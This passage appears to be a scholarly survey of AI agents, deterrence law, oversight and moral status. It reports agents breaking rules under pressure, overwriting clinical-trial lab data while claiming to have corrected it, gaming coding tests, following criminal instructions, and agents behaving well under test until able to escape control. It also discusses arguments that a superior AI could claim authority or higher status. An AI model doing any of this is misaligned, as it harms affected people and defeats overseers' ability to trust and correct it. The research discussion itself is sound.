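*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 jobs, each with a performance target. In one job, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. The database held only 30 patients who qualified and another 25 whose laboratory results were slightly too high. One model overwrote the results of all 25 and reported that it had corrected the data. Most of the models broke an ethical, legal or safety rule in at least a quarter of their runs. Grok 4.20 did so most often, in 62.8% of its runs.

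Claude Opus 4.7 never gave in to this sort of pressure. With only 40 scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%, but the result shows that agents can resist it. When Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors, the violation rate had risen in four product families and fallen in five, so developers do not automatically fix the problem as models improve.

In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario where this meant covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments, and the other four resisted.

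Neither experiment included people, who also cut corners to meet targets. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) compared models with people by asking 11 models and 176 people to choose pictures for a web page, a T-shirt or a slide deck. Half the pictures were in the public domain and half were under copyright, and the only reliable way to tell was to open a file's copyright notice.

| What the instructions said | People who chose a copyrighted picture | Leading commercial models |
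|---|---|---|
| Nothing about copyright | 33–40% | 38–44% |
| Respect copyright | 0–7% | 10–18% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 46–50% | 20–38% |

When nobody mentioned copyright, the models were only slightly worse than people at avoiding copyrighted pictures. They were clearly worse than people when told to respect copyright, and better when told to ignore it. Under that last instruction, models that anyone can download did worst, choosing copyrighted pictures in 52% to 67% of runs. Hui and colleagues also examined 100 violations by three of the models, and in about 45 of them the agent had never opened the notice. Those cases look more like carelessness than defiance, and a better-designed agent could be made to check. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tested agents on harmless requests under European law, similarly found that giving them the text of the relevant regulation helped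 but did not guarantee compliance.

### Whether threats change what they do

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested the theories of Austin, Holmes and their critics more directly. Twelve models, acting as a company's purchasing assistant with instructions to keep costs down, had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. State regulation required an environmentally certified supplier. The cheapest certified one charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

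When the instructions said only that the regulation "requires" certification, ten of the models complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%. Five models still complied every time. When the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100%.

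The formula accounts for Gemini's behaviour very well. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so a $2,400 fine could deter only if an audit was certain. But the formula does not explain why the model obeyed when no fine was mentioned. People can react the same way. In a 2000 study, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they took the fine as a price.

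Since the company would have paid the fine, these models acted as "bad men" on their employer's behalf, much as Lemley and Casey predicted. But the other models behaved more as Hart would have hoped, at least outwardly. Over all the combinations of wording and fine, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Okamoto and colleagues could not predict a model's compliance rate from its benchmark scores or from what its developer said about its training.

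Even the models that complied more often were easy to sway. No model complied more than 9% of the time when the instructions described the regulation neutrally, with a small and unlikely fine, and an employee said the purchase was urgent. A board policy of putting cost first reduced compliance to between 0% and 4% in five models, whatever the fine.

Other experiments have tested whether agents react to being caught. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town in which AI agents could steal from, threaten and punch one another, and could report crimes. Of 57 punishments, 49 were followed by another crime by the same agent, typically within an hour of simulated time. These figures are limited evidence because one agent received 54 of the punishments, and its instructions told it to stir up conflict. All the agents also used models from one family,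 and Hyland-Wood and colleagues had helped to design the crime-prevention product they were testing. The agent told to stir up conflict is still a good illustration of a *w* of zero, because punishment did not frustrate the goal it had been given.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, studied cheating rather than crime. They gave models 20 programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass every test only by cheating. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every change to the files had no reliable effect on cheating. Adding one sentence that gave the specification priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 runs that included it.

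*Law in Silico* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. Models simulated the inhabitants of several countries, and the simulated crime rate fell as the perceived punishment became more severe. But this may only show that models can imitate how people respond to punishment, not that punishment would deter the models themselves.

Present-day agents therefore seem to respond more reliably to a clear instruction than to a threat. A company that wants its agents to obey the law can instruct them to, but this gives no protection against a company that doesn't, because the same agents may follow the opposite instruction just as readily. None of the agents tested was superhuman, and researchers could read everything they did, so the experiments do not show how an agent would behave if it could keep its *p* close to zero.

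### Overseers who know less and work more slowly

A regulator has to detect violations before it can punish them, and that is difficult too. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 trades a second around the clock, or 86.4 million a day. A team that reviews 1,000 trades a day will look at about one in 86,000. Software can screen all of them, but someone has to define what counts as suspicious, and the agent may invent a new kind of fraud. The regulator can't always rely on the company for information, either. OpenAI, for example, failed to notice the Hugging Face attack.

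Regulators can also use AI to police AI agents, but researchers have found that current monitoring systems still miss some of what agents do. Kolt also warns that enforcement by superhuman AI could be too effective. If it detected every minor offence, people could no longer get away with disobeying an unjust law, and someone who wanted to challenge a law in court might be punished before the case got there. A state that built such a system to control AI agents would be tempted to use it on people too.

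Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on people to oversee "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it with a button or similar means. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

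The duty was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those used in hiring, and until August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

It is much easier for a company to install a stop button than to make sure the person beside it knows when to press it. In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms they were capable of reading themselves. The radiologists were shown suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

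In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that adding a person to an AI system tended to make the results worse when the system was better at the task on its own. When the person was better, the two together tended to do better than either alone. A likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine's answer.

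If that pattern continues, the kind of oversight that Article 14 requires will work least well for the most capable systems. But these experiments mostly measured average accuracy, and an overseer who makes a hundred decisions slightly worse is still worth having if they prevent one catastrophe. To do that with a superhuman system, the overseer would have to recognise the catastrophe in advance, perhaps from a plan in which every step looked sensible.

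### Forbidding the system before it exists

If threats may not work on such a system and overseers may not understand it, the remaining option is to stop anyone from building it. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued for this in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024). They were concerned with agents that plan over long periods to achieve a goal, especially those trained with rewards. Because people who control the reward can withhold it, a sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to take control of it and to stop them from interfering afterwards.

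Cohen and colleagues argued that testing would not settle whether a particular agent was safe. If the test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control, the test is dangerous. If it doesn't, a capable agent may notice and behave well until it gets a real opportunity. They concluded that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

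The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, has a wider scope. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Its tens of thousands of signatories include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI. The statement is only a few lines long and leaves the details to governments.

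Most of the practical objections concern those details. The usual definition of superintelligence describes what a system can do, and developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it. A ban that used this definition might not apply until somebody had already built the banned system. Legislators could instead use a stand-in such as the amount of computation used in training, as the AI Act does when it places extra duties on the makers of the largest models. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could build the same model with a twenty-seventh of the computation. A threshold low enough to allow for this would also catch many harmless systems.

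Cohen and colleagues have a narrower target, which helps, but many customers want AI agents that can plan long-term. Someone would have to decide how much long-term planning to allow.

A ban also has to be checked. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspections, and then ran an enormous secret programme of biological weapons. A government that halted its own AI projects would want better assurance that others had done the same. Large data centres are harder to hide than laboratories, because they use as much electricity as a town and need specialised chips that few companies can make. But inspectors can't tell from counting the chips whether they are training a forbidden agent or answering customers' questions. Supporters of a ban can reply that inspections don't have to be perfect. If a forbidden project takes many months and thousands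 of chips, inspectors have many chances to find it before it succeeds.

In terms of the deterrence formula, a ban replaces an AI that the law may be unable to deter with company directors whom it can. Directors can be fined or imprisoned, and they would struggle to hide a building the size of an aircraft hangar. Legislators have long used prohibition in this way. For example, they forbid people to make nerve gas at home rather than waiting to punish whoever releases it.

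This favours the continuity view, because such a ban needs no new type of legal person and no new theory of why people should obey. But its supporters start from the discontinuity view's claim that ordinary sanctions could fail once the system exists. The two views are compatible only as long as the ban works. If somebody built the system anyway, a court could still imprison the directors, but that would not stop the system.

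## Whether equal rights depend on roughly equal abilities

According to one long tradition in philosophy, people have rights against each other partly because nobody is vastly more powerful than everybody else. If people could not restrain a superhuman AI and had to hope that it restrained itself, they would probably appeal to their rights, but on this view they might not have any rights against it.

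### Hume, Hart and Rawls

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined creatures that live among people and can reason but are too weak in body and mind to resist anyone or make anyone fear their anger. Hume thought people should treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice. If a farmer wanted a creature's field, the creature would have to hand it over, and its only protection would be the farmer's kindness.

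Hume reached this conclusion by asking when justice is useful. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will keep them alive without asking who owns it. Justice is useful in ordinary life, which lies between these extremes. Hume held that people have justice because it is useful, and that it binds them only for that reason. On his account, a rule against robbing creatures who can never hit back would not bind the robbers, because it would do nothing for them.

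But justice would greatly benefit the creatures. Hume reaches his conclusion only by leaving them out when he counts the benefits, and the dispute is about whether they should count.

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart listed some obvious facts that give people who want to survive a good reason to have rules against violence and theft. One is "approximate equality". People differ in strength and intelligence, but no one can dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Everyone therefore gains from a system in which everyone holds back.

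Hart's claim is about what people have reason to do, given what they want. He said that a giant who never slept would gain little by sparing his neighbours, not that the giant would be morally free to rob them. Hart also recognised that a group can run a working legal system that protects only its own members, as slave-owning societies did.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls adopted Hume's conditions and called them the circumstances of justice. The blog post *circumstances of justice* (2005) lists them: many individuals share a territory, their physical and mental powers are roughly similar, they are vulnerable to attack, and resources are moderately scarce. Rawls thought that without such conditions there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage in a world without danger. These conditions explain when questions of justice arise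 but do not justify any answer to them. To justify an answer, Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own talents or place in society.

### Before and after AI becomes stronger

Most AI agents today are in much the same position as Hume's creatures. Their developers can delete or retrain them, and the agents can do little to stop them. On Hume's account, a developer owes such an agent kindness at most, and presumably only if it can suffer. A superintelligence that could defeat every army on Earth would reverse these positions, and people would keep their homes and savings only with its permission.

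On Hume's account, justice between humans and AI would therefore apply only while neither side can control the other. If people could switch off any AI system until 2035, and nobody could stop one after 2040, the two sides would have claims of justice against each other for five years. The bargain Salib and Goldstein propose, in which both sides trade because neither can safely attack, would also work best in those years. After 2040 the AI could expect obedience from people, but Hume would not have called this justice, because he thought society requires some degree of equality.

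The gap in power might be smaller than it looks. Hume believed that men had the physical force to deny women all property, but that women could usually charm and persuade them into sharing it. People might likewise keep control of something a stronger AI wanted, such as its electricity supply. The strong can also misjudge their own superiority. Hume wrote that Europeans' power over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the position of people dealing with animals, and led Europeans to abandon justice and even humanity. His description of Native Americans is prejudiced, but his remark is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to be too superior to owe others justice.

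There may also be more than one superhuman AI. If ten of them had different goals and were evenly matched, Hart's approximate equality would hold among them, and each would have a reason to accept common rules. Those rules might protect human property. They might equally resemble the rules European governments agreed on in the 1880s for dividing up Africa, which reduced fighting among Europeans but did not protect Africans.

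Rough equality of power has a serious problem as a justification of rights, even without AI. A newborn baby cannot resist anybody, yet stealing her inheritance is plainly unjust. Hume could reply that the baby will grow up or that her relatives will defend her, but neither reply covers an orphan with a severe disability. Martha Nussbaum raised this kind of objection to Rawls in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), arguing that a theory built on a bargain between rough equals treats people with severe disabilities as an afterthought. If the orphan has rights despite being powerless, people would not lose theirs by becoming powerless beside an AI. Rough equality is much better at explaining why selfish people follow the rules, and a far more powerful AI that cared only about its own goals would lack that reason to follow them.

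### When ordinary life becomes too difficult

An AI system would not need to be selfish to take away people's rights. It might do so to protect them.

In "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement", the philosopher Daniel Wikler asks what would follow if a large group became as superior to the average person as the average person is to adults who are not competent. He had in mind humans who use technology to become more intelligent, not AI. Bostrom and Julian Savulescu describe his argument about paternalism (restricting people's choices for their own good) in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, their introduction to the same book. Egalitarians don't have to believe that everyone is equally intelligent, only that all competent adults should have the same civic status. But most people accept restrictions on adults who are not competent, such as stopping them from voting or making certain financial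 decisions.

In outline, the argument runs:

1. Adults may run their own lives if they can cope with ordinary decisions without a serious risk of harm.
2. How much ability this takes depends on how society works.
3. A much more able group would arrange society to suit itself.
4. People who cope now might then be unable to cope, although nothing about them had changed.
5. The more able group could therefore be justified in supervising them.

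To support the second step, Wikler observes that some people with mild intellectual disabilities seem slow only once they move from a farm to a city. *Future Incompetence*, a blog post by Robin Hanson, quotes this passage and Wikler's conclusion that people "engineered to be born smart" could be within their rights to take away other people's rights. Wikler also wonders whether his readers will dislike the conclusion only because this time it applies to them.

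AI could have the same effect without anyone enhancing humans. Suppose Nadia has rented flats for years and has always read the lease, usually about 12 pages. Landlords and tenants then start using AI agents to negotiate, and the agents produce leases with 9,000 clauses that adjust the rent every hour. Rents fall by 15% on average, because the agents find terms that suit both sides. But a tenant who signs without an agent has a one in three chance of ending up with a debt she can't pay. Nadia is as clever as before, but she can no longer rent a flat safely on her own. On Wikler's argument, the state might be justified in appointing an AI guardian to sign for her.

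Present law would not go that far. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, people lack the capacity to make a decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to make it, and others must first take all practicable steps to help them decide. Nadia has no impairment, and her own AI adviser could give her a plain summary. Wikler could answer that doctors judge impairment partly by what is normal, which an enhanced majority would change. This answer doesn't carry over easily to AI, because AI agents are not people and their abilities would not change what is normal for humans. However, the gap in ability could be much larger than the one Wikler imagined, and every human would be less able than the AI.

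Allowing those leases is also a choice. Legislators could instead require every lease to be short enough for a tenant to read, and accept the loss of some of the savings. So the argument depends heavily on whether the more able have a right to build a society that others cannot cope with. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, points out that adults already assume such a right. They run democratic institutions that children and some cognitively disabled adults cannot take part in, and a far more able group might claim the same right over everyone else. The philosopher Allen Buchanan compared the situation to bridge players who exclude people who can only play Go Fish. Such exclusion seems much less fair when it keeps people from getting housing than when it keeps them out of a card game.

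Another reply is that children's poor decisions may not be what justifies adults' authority over them. In *Childhood and Personhood*, Schapiro distinguishes a "proficiency argument", on which adults may rule children because children choose badly, from an "attributability argument", on which they may do so because a child's choices are not yet fully her own. The proficiency argument would also let a superhuman AI rule adults, since they all choose badly by the AI's standards, but the attributability argument would not, because adults' choices are their own. For example, if Nadia turns down a cheaper flat to live near her sister, that decision is fully hers, even if an AI could prove that she would be happier elsewhere.

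*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* also rejects Wikler's conclusion, on the basis of classical liberalism. But a fixed test of competence would not protect people completely. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, den Hartogh (2015) explains that it remains an open question whether others may sometimes overrule even a competent person whose decision would harm her. An AI that could foresee harm far better than people can would find many more occasions to overrule them.

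### Whether more ability brings higher status

In Wikler's argument, people lose some liberties but count for as much as before. A more radical possibility is that a superhuman being would matter more than people do. Philosophers call this a question of moral status, meaning how much a being counts in its own right compared with others.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Buchanan argued against the idea of a moral status higher than that of persons. In his view, a being is a person if it can reason about what to do, answer for its conduct and hold others to account. Reasoning better than this threshold requires does not raise its status. Similarly, a racing driver has no more right of way at a junction than someone who barely passed the driving test.

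Rawls gave a similar answer. He argued that people are equals if they can form a plan of life and have a sense of justice, at least to a minimum degree. He compared them to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre.

A superhuman AI might surpass people in moral reasoning too, and Rawls's view handles this case well. He regarded unusual skill in applying principles of justice as a talent like any other, which might qualify someone for a particular office but would not entitle them to more basic liberty than anyone else. A superhuman AI with a sense of justice would therefore be entitled to the same basic liberty as people, and one without a sense of justice might not be entitled to it, however intelligent it was.

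This fits poorly with Rawls's circumstances of justice, which include rough equality of power, since such an AI could be an equal person while being far from equal in power. But Rawls also held that natural duties, such as the duty not to be cruel, apply between all moral persons regardless of what institutions they share. This suggests that people would keep their most important claims even if rough equality were lost.

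The usual objection to thresholds is that they are arbitrary. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* asks why a being just above the line should get a status that a being just below it does not. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, describes Stan Husi's sharper version, which is that taking away enough of a person's rationality is supposed to change her status enormously, but adding the same amount is not supposed to change it at all. The top category also begins just below humans, which is suspiciously convenient for them.

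Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong*, suggests that personhood might be a weak threshold. A language school puts students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but moves those who improve enough to the advanced class. In the same way, differences in reasoning between humans might not affect their moral status, while a much larger difference would. Agar calls beings with the higher status post-persons.

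Agar gives an inductive argument that this category exists. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and people have more. Since practical reasoning can improve without limit, it would be odd if no improvement beyond the human level ever raised moral status further. But each increase in this series comes with a new ability. Sheep can suffer, and people can also give and demand reasons. An AI that was merely much better at giving reasons would not have a new ability of this kind.

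Agar replies that people could not describe the next step even if there were one. Anyone who really understood the kind of reasoning that makes someone a post-person could do it, and so would already be one. He concludes that people should defer to sincere beings that reason better than they do, just as a student who finds it absurd that 0.999… equals 1 should believe the mathematicians.

This is the hardest challenge that a superior moral reasoner poses for Buchanan's threshold, because the AI might understand the threshold perfectly and still reject it. But the comparison with mathematics is generous, because mathematicians have a long record of results that others have checked, and they gain nothing if 0.999… equals 1. An AI that claimed a higher status for itself would be judging in its own favour, and people would have no independent way to tell whether it was sincere. Agar's argument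 also leaves open what the AI would conclude. A better moral reasoner might decide that Buchanan was right, or that people had badly underestimated the moral status of sheep.

### What a higher status would permit

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that if post-persons had a higher moral status than people, killing one would be harder to justify. Most people accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few innocent people in an extreme emergency. But even if it would be right to sacrifice one person to save 10,000 others, it might be wrong to sacrifice one post-person to save them.

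Agar expects the effects to go far beyond emergencies. Scientists give rhesus monkeys fatal diseases to find treatments for humans, and post-persons might be entitled to do the same to people. Agar assumes that post-persons would never abuse their power and would treat people exactly as people deserve, so this harm would involve no wrongdoing on their part. He concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating them, because their needs would take precedence over people's. Agar was discussing human enhancement, but his argument, if it works, applies equally to building an AI with the same moral status, even a benevolent one.

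The argument depends on why experiments of this kind on people are wrong. If they are wrong because people can reason about their own lives, people would keep their protection after a superior AI arrived, since they could still reason this way. They would lose it if the experiments are wrong because people have the highest status of anyone involved. Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits how people treat animals. But this supports the explanation only to the extent that people have good reasons for treating animals that way, and many philosophers think those reasons are poor.

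How people treat each other is also evidence against the idea that equal rights depend on roughly equal abilities. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), McMahan notes that most people think it permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, while nobody proposes treating humans with severe cognitive disabilities this way. So most people do not, in practice, rank humans by ability, even when the differences are very large. McMahan considers justifying both attitudes an unsolved problem. People who believe in equality for the least able humans have no obvious reason to give it up when something more able than any human appears.

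Christiano (2014) ends a defence of equality with two possible responses to unequal rationality. The first is to accept that unequal rationality creates some differences in status, alongside equality in other respects. The second is to treat differences above a threshold like differences in talent, which call for some redistribution. On the second response, a superhuman AI that earned most of the world's income would have duties to share it.

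### Claims that do not rest on intelligence

Some philosophers base moral claims on sentience, the ability to have experiences such as pain. Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that equal suffering matters equally, whoever is suffering. On this view, a superhuman AI would have to give the pain of a person's broken leg as much weight as a similar pain of its own, however skilled it was at moral reasoning. An AI that felt nothing would have no claims of this kind.

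Sentience therefore gives people claims that no difference in intelligence can remove, but these claims are much weaker than equal rights. People who take animal suffering seriously do not usually think animals should vote. An AI that could feel far more than any human might also have stronger claims to scarce resources. Shulman and Bostrom raised this difficulty about digital minds.

Gray bases moral status on vulnerability instead. He expects enhanced humans to gain direct control over their mental states, perhaps by turning down their own pain or grief. They would then be less vulnerable than other people, so on this view their moral status would be lower. An AI that could switch off its own distress and restore itself from a backup might also have lower status. Its skill at moral reasoning would make no difference, because that skill doesn't make anyone easier or harder to hurt.

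Gray's view is almost the reverse of Hume's. On Hume's view, an AI agent gains claims of justice as it becomes harder to coerce, while on Gray's, its claims are strongest when its developer can do anything to it. But vulnerability is a better guide to what a particular being needs than to how much it matters. A patient under anaesthetic is not vulnerable to pain, and nobody thinks she matters less while she is unconscious.

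### Rights that nobody can enforce

Even if all these philosophers agreed that people would keep equal rights, a superhuman AI might ignore those rights. A political prisoner has a right to a fair trial whether or not the dictator grants one, but the right alone does not free him. Hume could be wrong about what people owe the powerless creatures he describes, and his description could still match how people would live under an indifferent superintelligence.

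Babies cannot enforce their own rights, so adults do it for them. If an AI were stronger than every human institution, people would also need someone to enforce their rights, and perhaps only other AI systems could. Governments could also try to prolong rough equality of power, for example by preventing any single system from becoming much more powerful than its rivals. Even if people have rights regardless of how powerful they are, this would be worth doing because enforcing those rights largely depends on equal power.

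Chesterman suggests that people may eventually ask whether AI systems will grant them legal recognition, rather than whether to grant it to AI systems. People could seek a promise of recognition while they still have something to bargain with. But, as with Salib and Goldstein's bargain, a selfish AI would keep the promise only as long as it had to.

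## Whether human lawmakers and judges keep their authority over better reasoners

A superhuman AI could respect everyone's rights and still make human lawmakers look unnecessary. Suppose a riverside town's council decides how high above the water people must build. The council has twice set the level too low, and both times the new houses flooded. An AI system has predicted the last ten floods to within a few centimetres. Anyone who wants a dry house would do better to build to the AI system's figure, so it is reasonable to ask why the council's figure should be the law.

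### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) makes this a serious question. He argued that a directive normally binds people if following it, rather than their own judgment, helps them act better on the reasons they already have. The residents already have reasons to keep their houses dry and to avoid paying for needless height. The council is supposed to weigh those reasons for them, and they should then build to its figure without recalculating it themselves.

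Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. A directive binds people if following it helps them act on the reasons they already have.
2. On many subjects, a superhuman AI's directives would do this better than any legislature's.
3. So on those subjects the AI has authority, and the legislature has less of it or none.

Nobody has to vote for the AI at any point in this argument. But Raz put several limits on authority, and they matter here.

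On Raz's account, authority is limited to particular subjects and particular people. He thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's directives on drug safety, even though other people were. An AI system that predicted floods perfectly would therefore gain no authority over inheritance or divorce. Raz also held that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Few people, for example, would want an authority to choose their spouse, however good its record.

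He added that people must be able to find out reliably who has authority. Ten accurate flood predictions are decent evidence that an AI system is reliable about floods, but no AI system has a comparable record of writing constitutions. Much of the law works by getting people to do the same thing, such as driving on the same side of the road, so a political authority needs enough power to make most people follow it. An AI system can't coordinate traffic if nobody obeys it, even if its plan is the best one.

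A simpler reply is that the council can adopt the AI system's figure. Residents would then do just as well by obeying the council, and the second step would no longer favour the AI. This works as long as the council usually takes good advice. If it kept overruling the system and houses kept flooding, residents would, on Raz's account, have less and less reason to treat the council's figure as binding.

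### Being right and being in charge

The political philosopher David Estlund would reject the argument at the first step. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he describes an "expert/boss fallacy", the assumption that whoever knows best should be in charge. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know what a stranger should have for lunch, but that knowledge doesn't give her the right to choose it for him.

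Estlund holds that political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the moral and political experts are, so "the experts should rule" fails this test even if experts exist. He also worried that rule by the educated might introduce biases that educated people share but nobody has noticed. Rule by an AI system could do the same, especially if a single company had trained it.

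The flood example shows this reply at its strongest. Every reasonable resident could accept the AI system's record as proof that it predicts floods well. But the council must also decide whether to spend its money on a wall for the poorest street or on moving the school uphill, and the system's record of predicting floods can't show that it weighs those claims correctly.

Estlund thinks expertise matters. He defends democracy partly because he thinks it makes better decisions than chance would, and he allows that people can sometimes come under an authority they never accepted. In one of his examples, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured after a crash. The passenger can't escape her authority by refusing to accept it, because refusing would be wrong. An AI system that alone knew which streets were about to flood might have this kind of authority for an afternoon, but permanent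 rule would be much harder to justify this way.

Being a better reasoner doesn't by itself give an AI system a right to rule. People could still choose to give it power, and whether that choice would be valid depends partly on how they came to make it.

### Moral advice from a machine

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should leave adults alone unless they harm others. One of his reasons was that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. AI could make this false. An assistant that had read a woman's messages and seen her purchases for ten years might predict better than she could whether she would enjoy a job in Aberdeen.

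Mill had other reasons that don't depend on this. He thought a person's own way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", and that people develop their judgment only by using it. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses and try legal cases, and thought that replacing people with them would be a considerable loss. Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, he argued that even a perfectly wise despot would leave the population mentally passive. If these reasons are good, the woman's assistant should tell her what it expects and let her decide.

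People might still want to defer to an AI system about what is right. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues took 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write advice on each. The 900 American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In an earlier experiment in the paper, participants also preferred an older model's moral explanations to those of ordinary Americans.

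These ratings show that readers liked the advice, but not that it was right. Nobody has an agreed set of correct answers to the dilemmas, and readers who need an ethicist's advice may not be able to recognise the best answer reliably. More worryingly, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes argued against it. Their 767 American participants tended to move towards whichever answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The two answers can't both be correct, so the advice must have misled some of the people it influenced.

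Showing that an AI system meets Raz's test would require evidence that people who follow its moral advice act better than they otherwise would. Researchers could gather such evidence for some parts of morality by checking whether people who took the advice broke fewer promises or later had fewer regrets. But anyone who disagreed with the AI system about what counts as acting better could reject the results.

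### What happens when AI decides cases

Judges at least have statutes and precedents to follow, which makes it easier to test whether AI can do their work. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, the reverse of the result for the judges. Law students had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model into deciding more like a human judge, but failed.

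In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave a newer model, GPT-5, a car accident case that 61 federal judges had also decided. The court first had to work out which state's law applied. Some American states use the law of the place where the accident happened, a fairly rigid rule. Others use the law of the state most closely connected to the case, which leaves more room for judgment. GPT-5 applied the correct law every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Posner and Saran warn that some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion, especially where the law left room for judgment.

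Jonathan Choi reached a less favorable conclusion in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). As Purushothama and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not ready for the bench*, Choi took five legal questions and had a model reword each of them 2,000 times. The answers changed with the wording, in ways that differed between models. Purushothama and colleagues found similar instability when they varied the form of a question more carefully. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

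These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. In the accident case, the law supplied an answer and the model had to find it. Choi's questions were about how to interpret disputed language, such as whether "flood" in an insurance policy includes water from a broken levee. A model could be completely reliable at the first task and close to arbitrary at the second, which takes up much of appeal courts' time. A court could make its rulings stable by asking the model each question in 2,000 ways and taking the most common answer, but the rulings would not necessarily be right.

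Human judges might not do well on Choi's test either. Nobody has asked one judge the same question 2,000 times.

The experiments also do not settle what good judging is. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges, since students apply the law as rigidly as the models do. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he thinks judges will rely on AI behind the scenes but that it is unlikely to replace them soon. In a case that could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

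### Persuasive opinions and answerable judges

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a test for AI judges. Evaluators would compare legal opinions by human judges and an AI system without knowing who wrote which. If they regularly found the AI system's opinions more persuasive, Volokh argued, "we should in principle accept it as a judge". He chose persuasiveness over correctness as the standard because lawyers have no agreed correct answers to hard cases, and they already judge a human judge's work largely by whether the reasoning convinces them.

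AI may be close to passing a version of this test. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law, then graded a mix of their colleagues' and AI answers without knowing the source. The AI answers won three-quarters of nearly 3,000 comparisons. However, the study tested AI as a tutor, and explaining contract law to a student is easier than deciding which of two witnesses is lying.

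Volokh's test depends on persuasiveness being a good sign of quality. It is a fairly good sign when writers and readers have similar abilities, because other lawyers can usually find the flaw in a bad argument. A superhuman writer might be able to hide every flaw. Evaluators could check for this by asking the AI system to write an opinion for each side. If they found both equally convincing, the persuasiveness of an opinion would be no evidence that its side ought to win.

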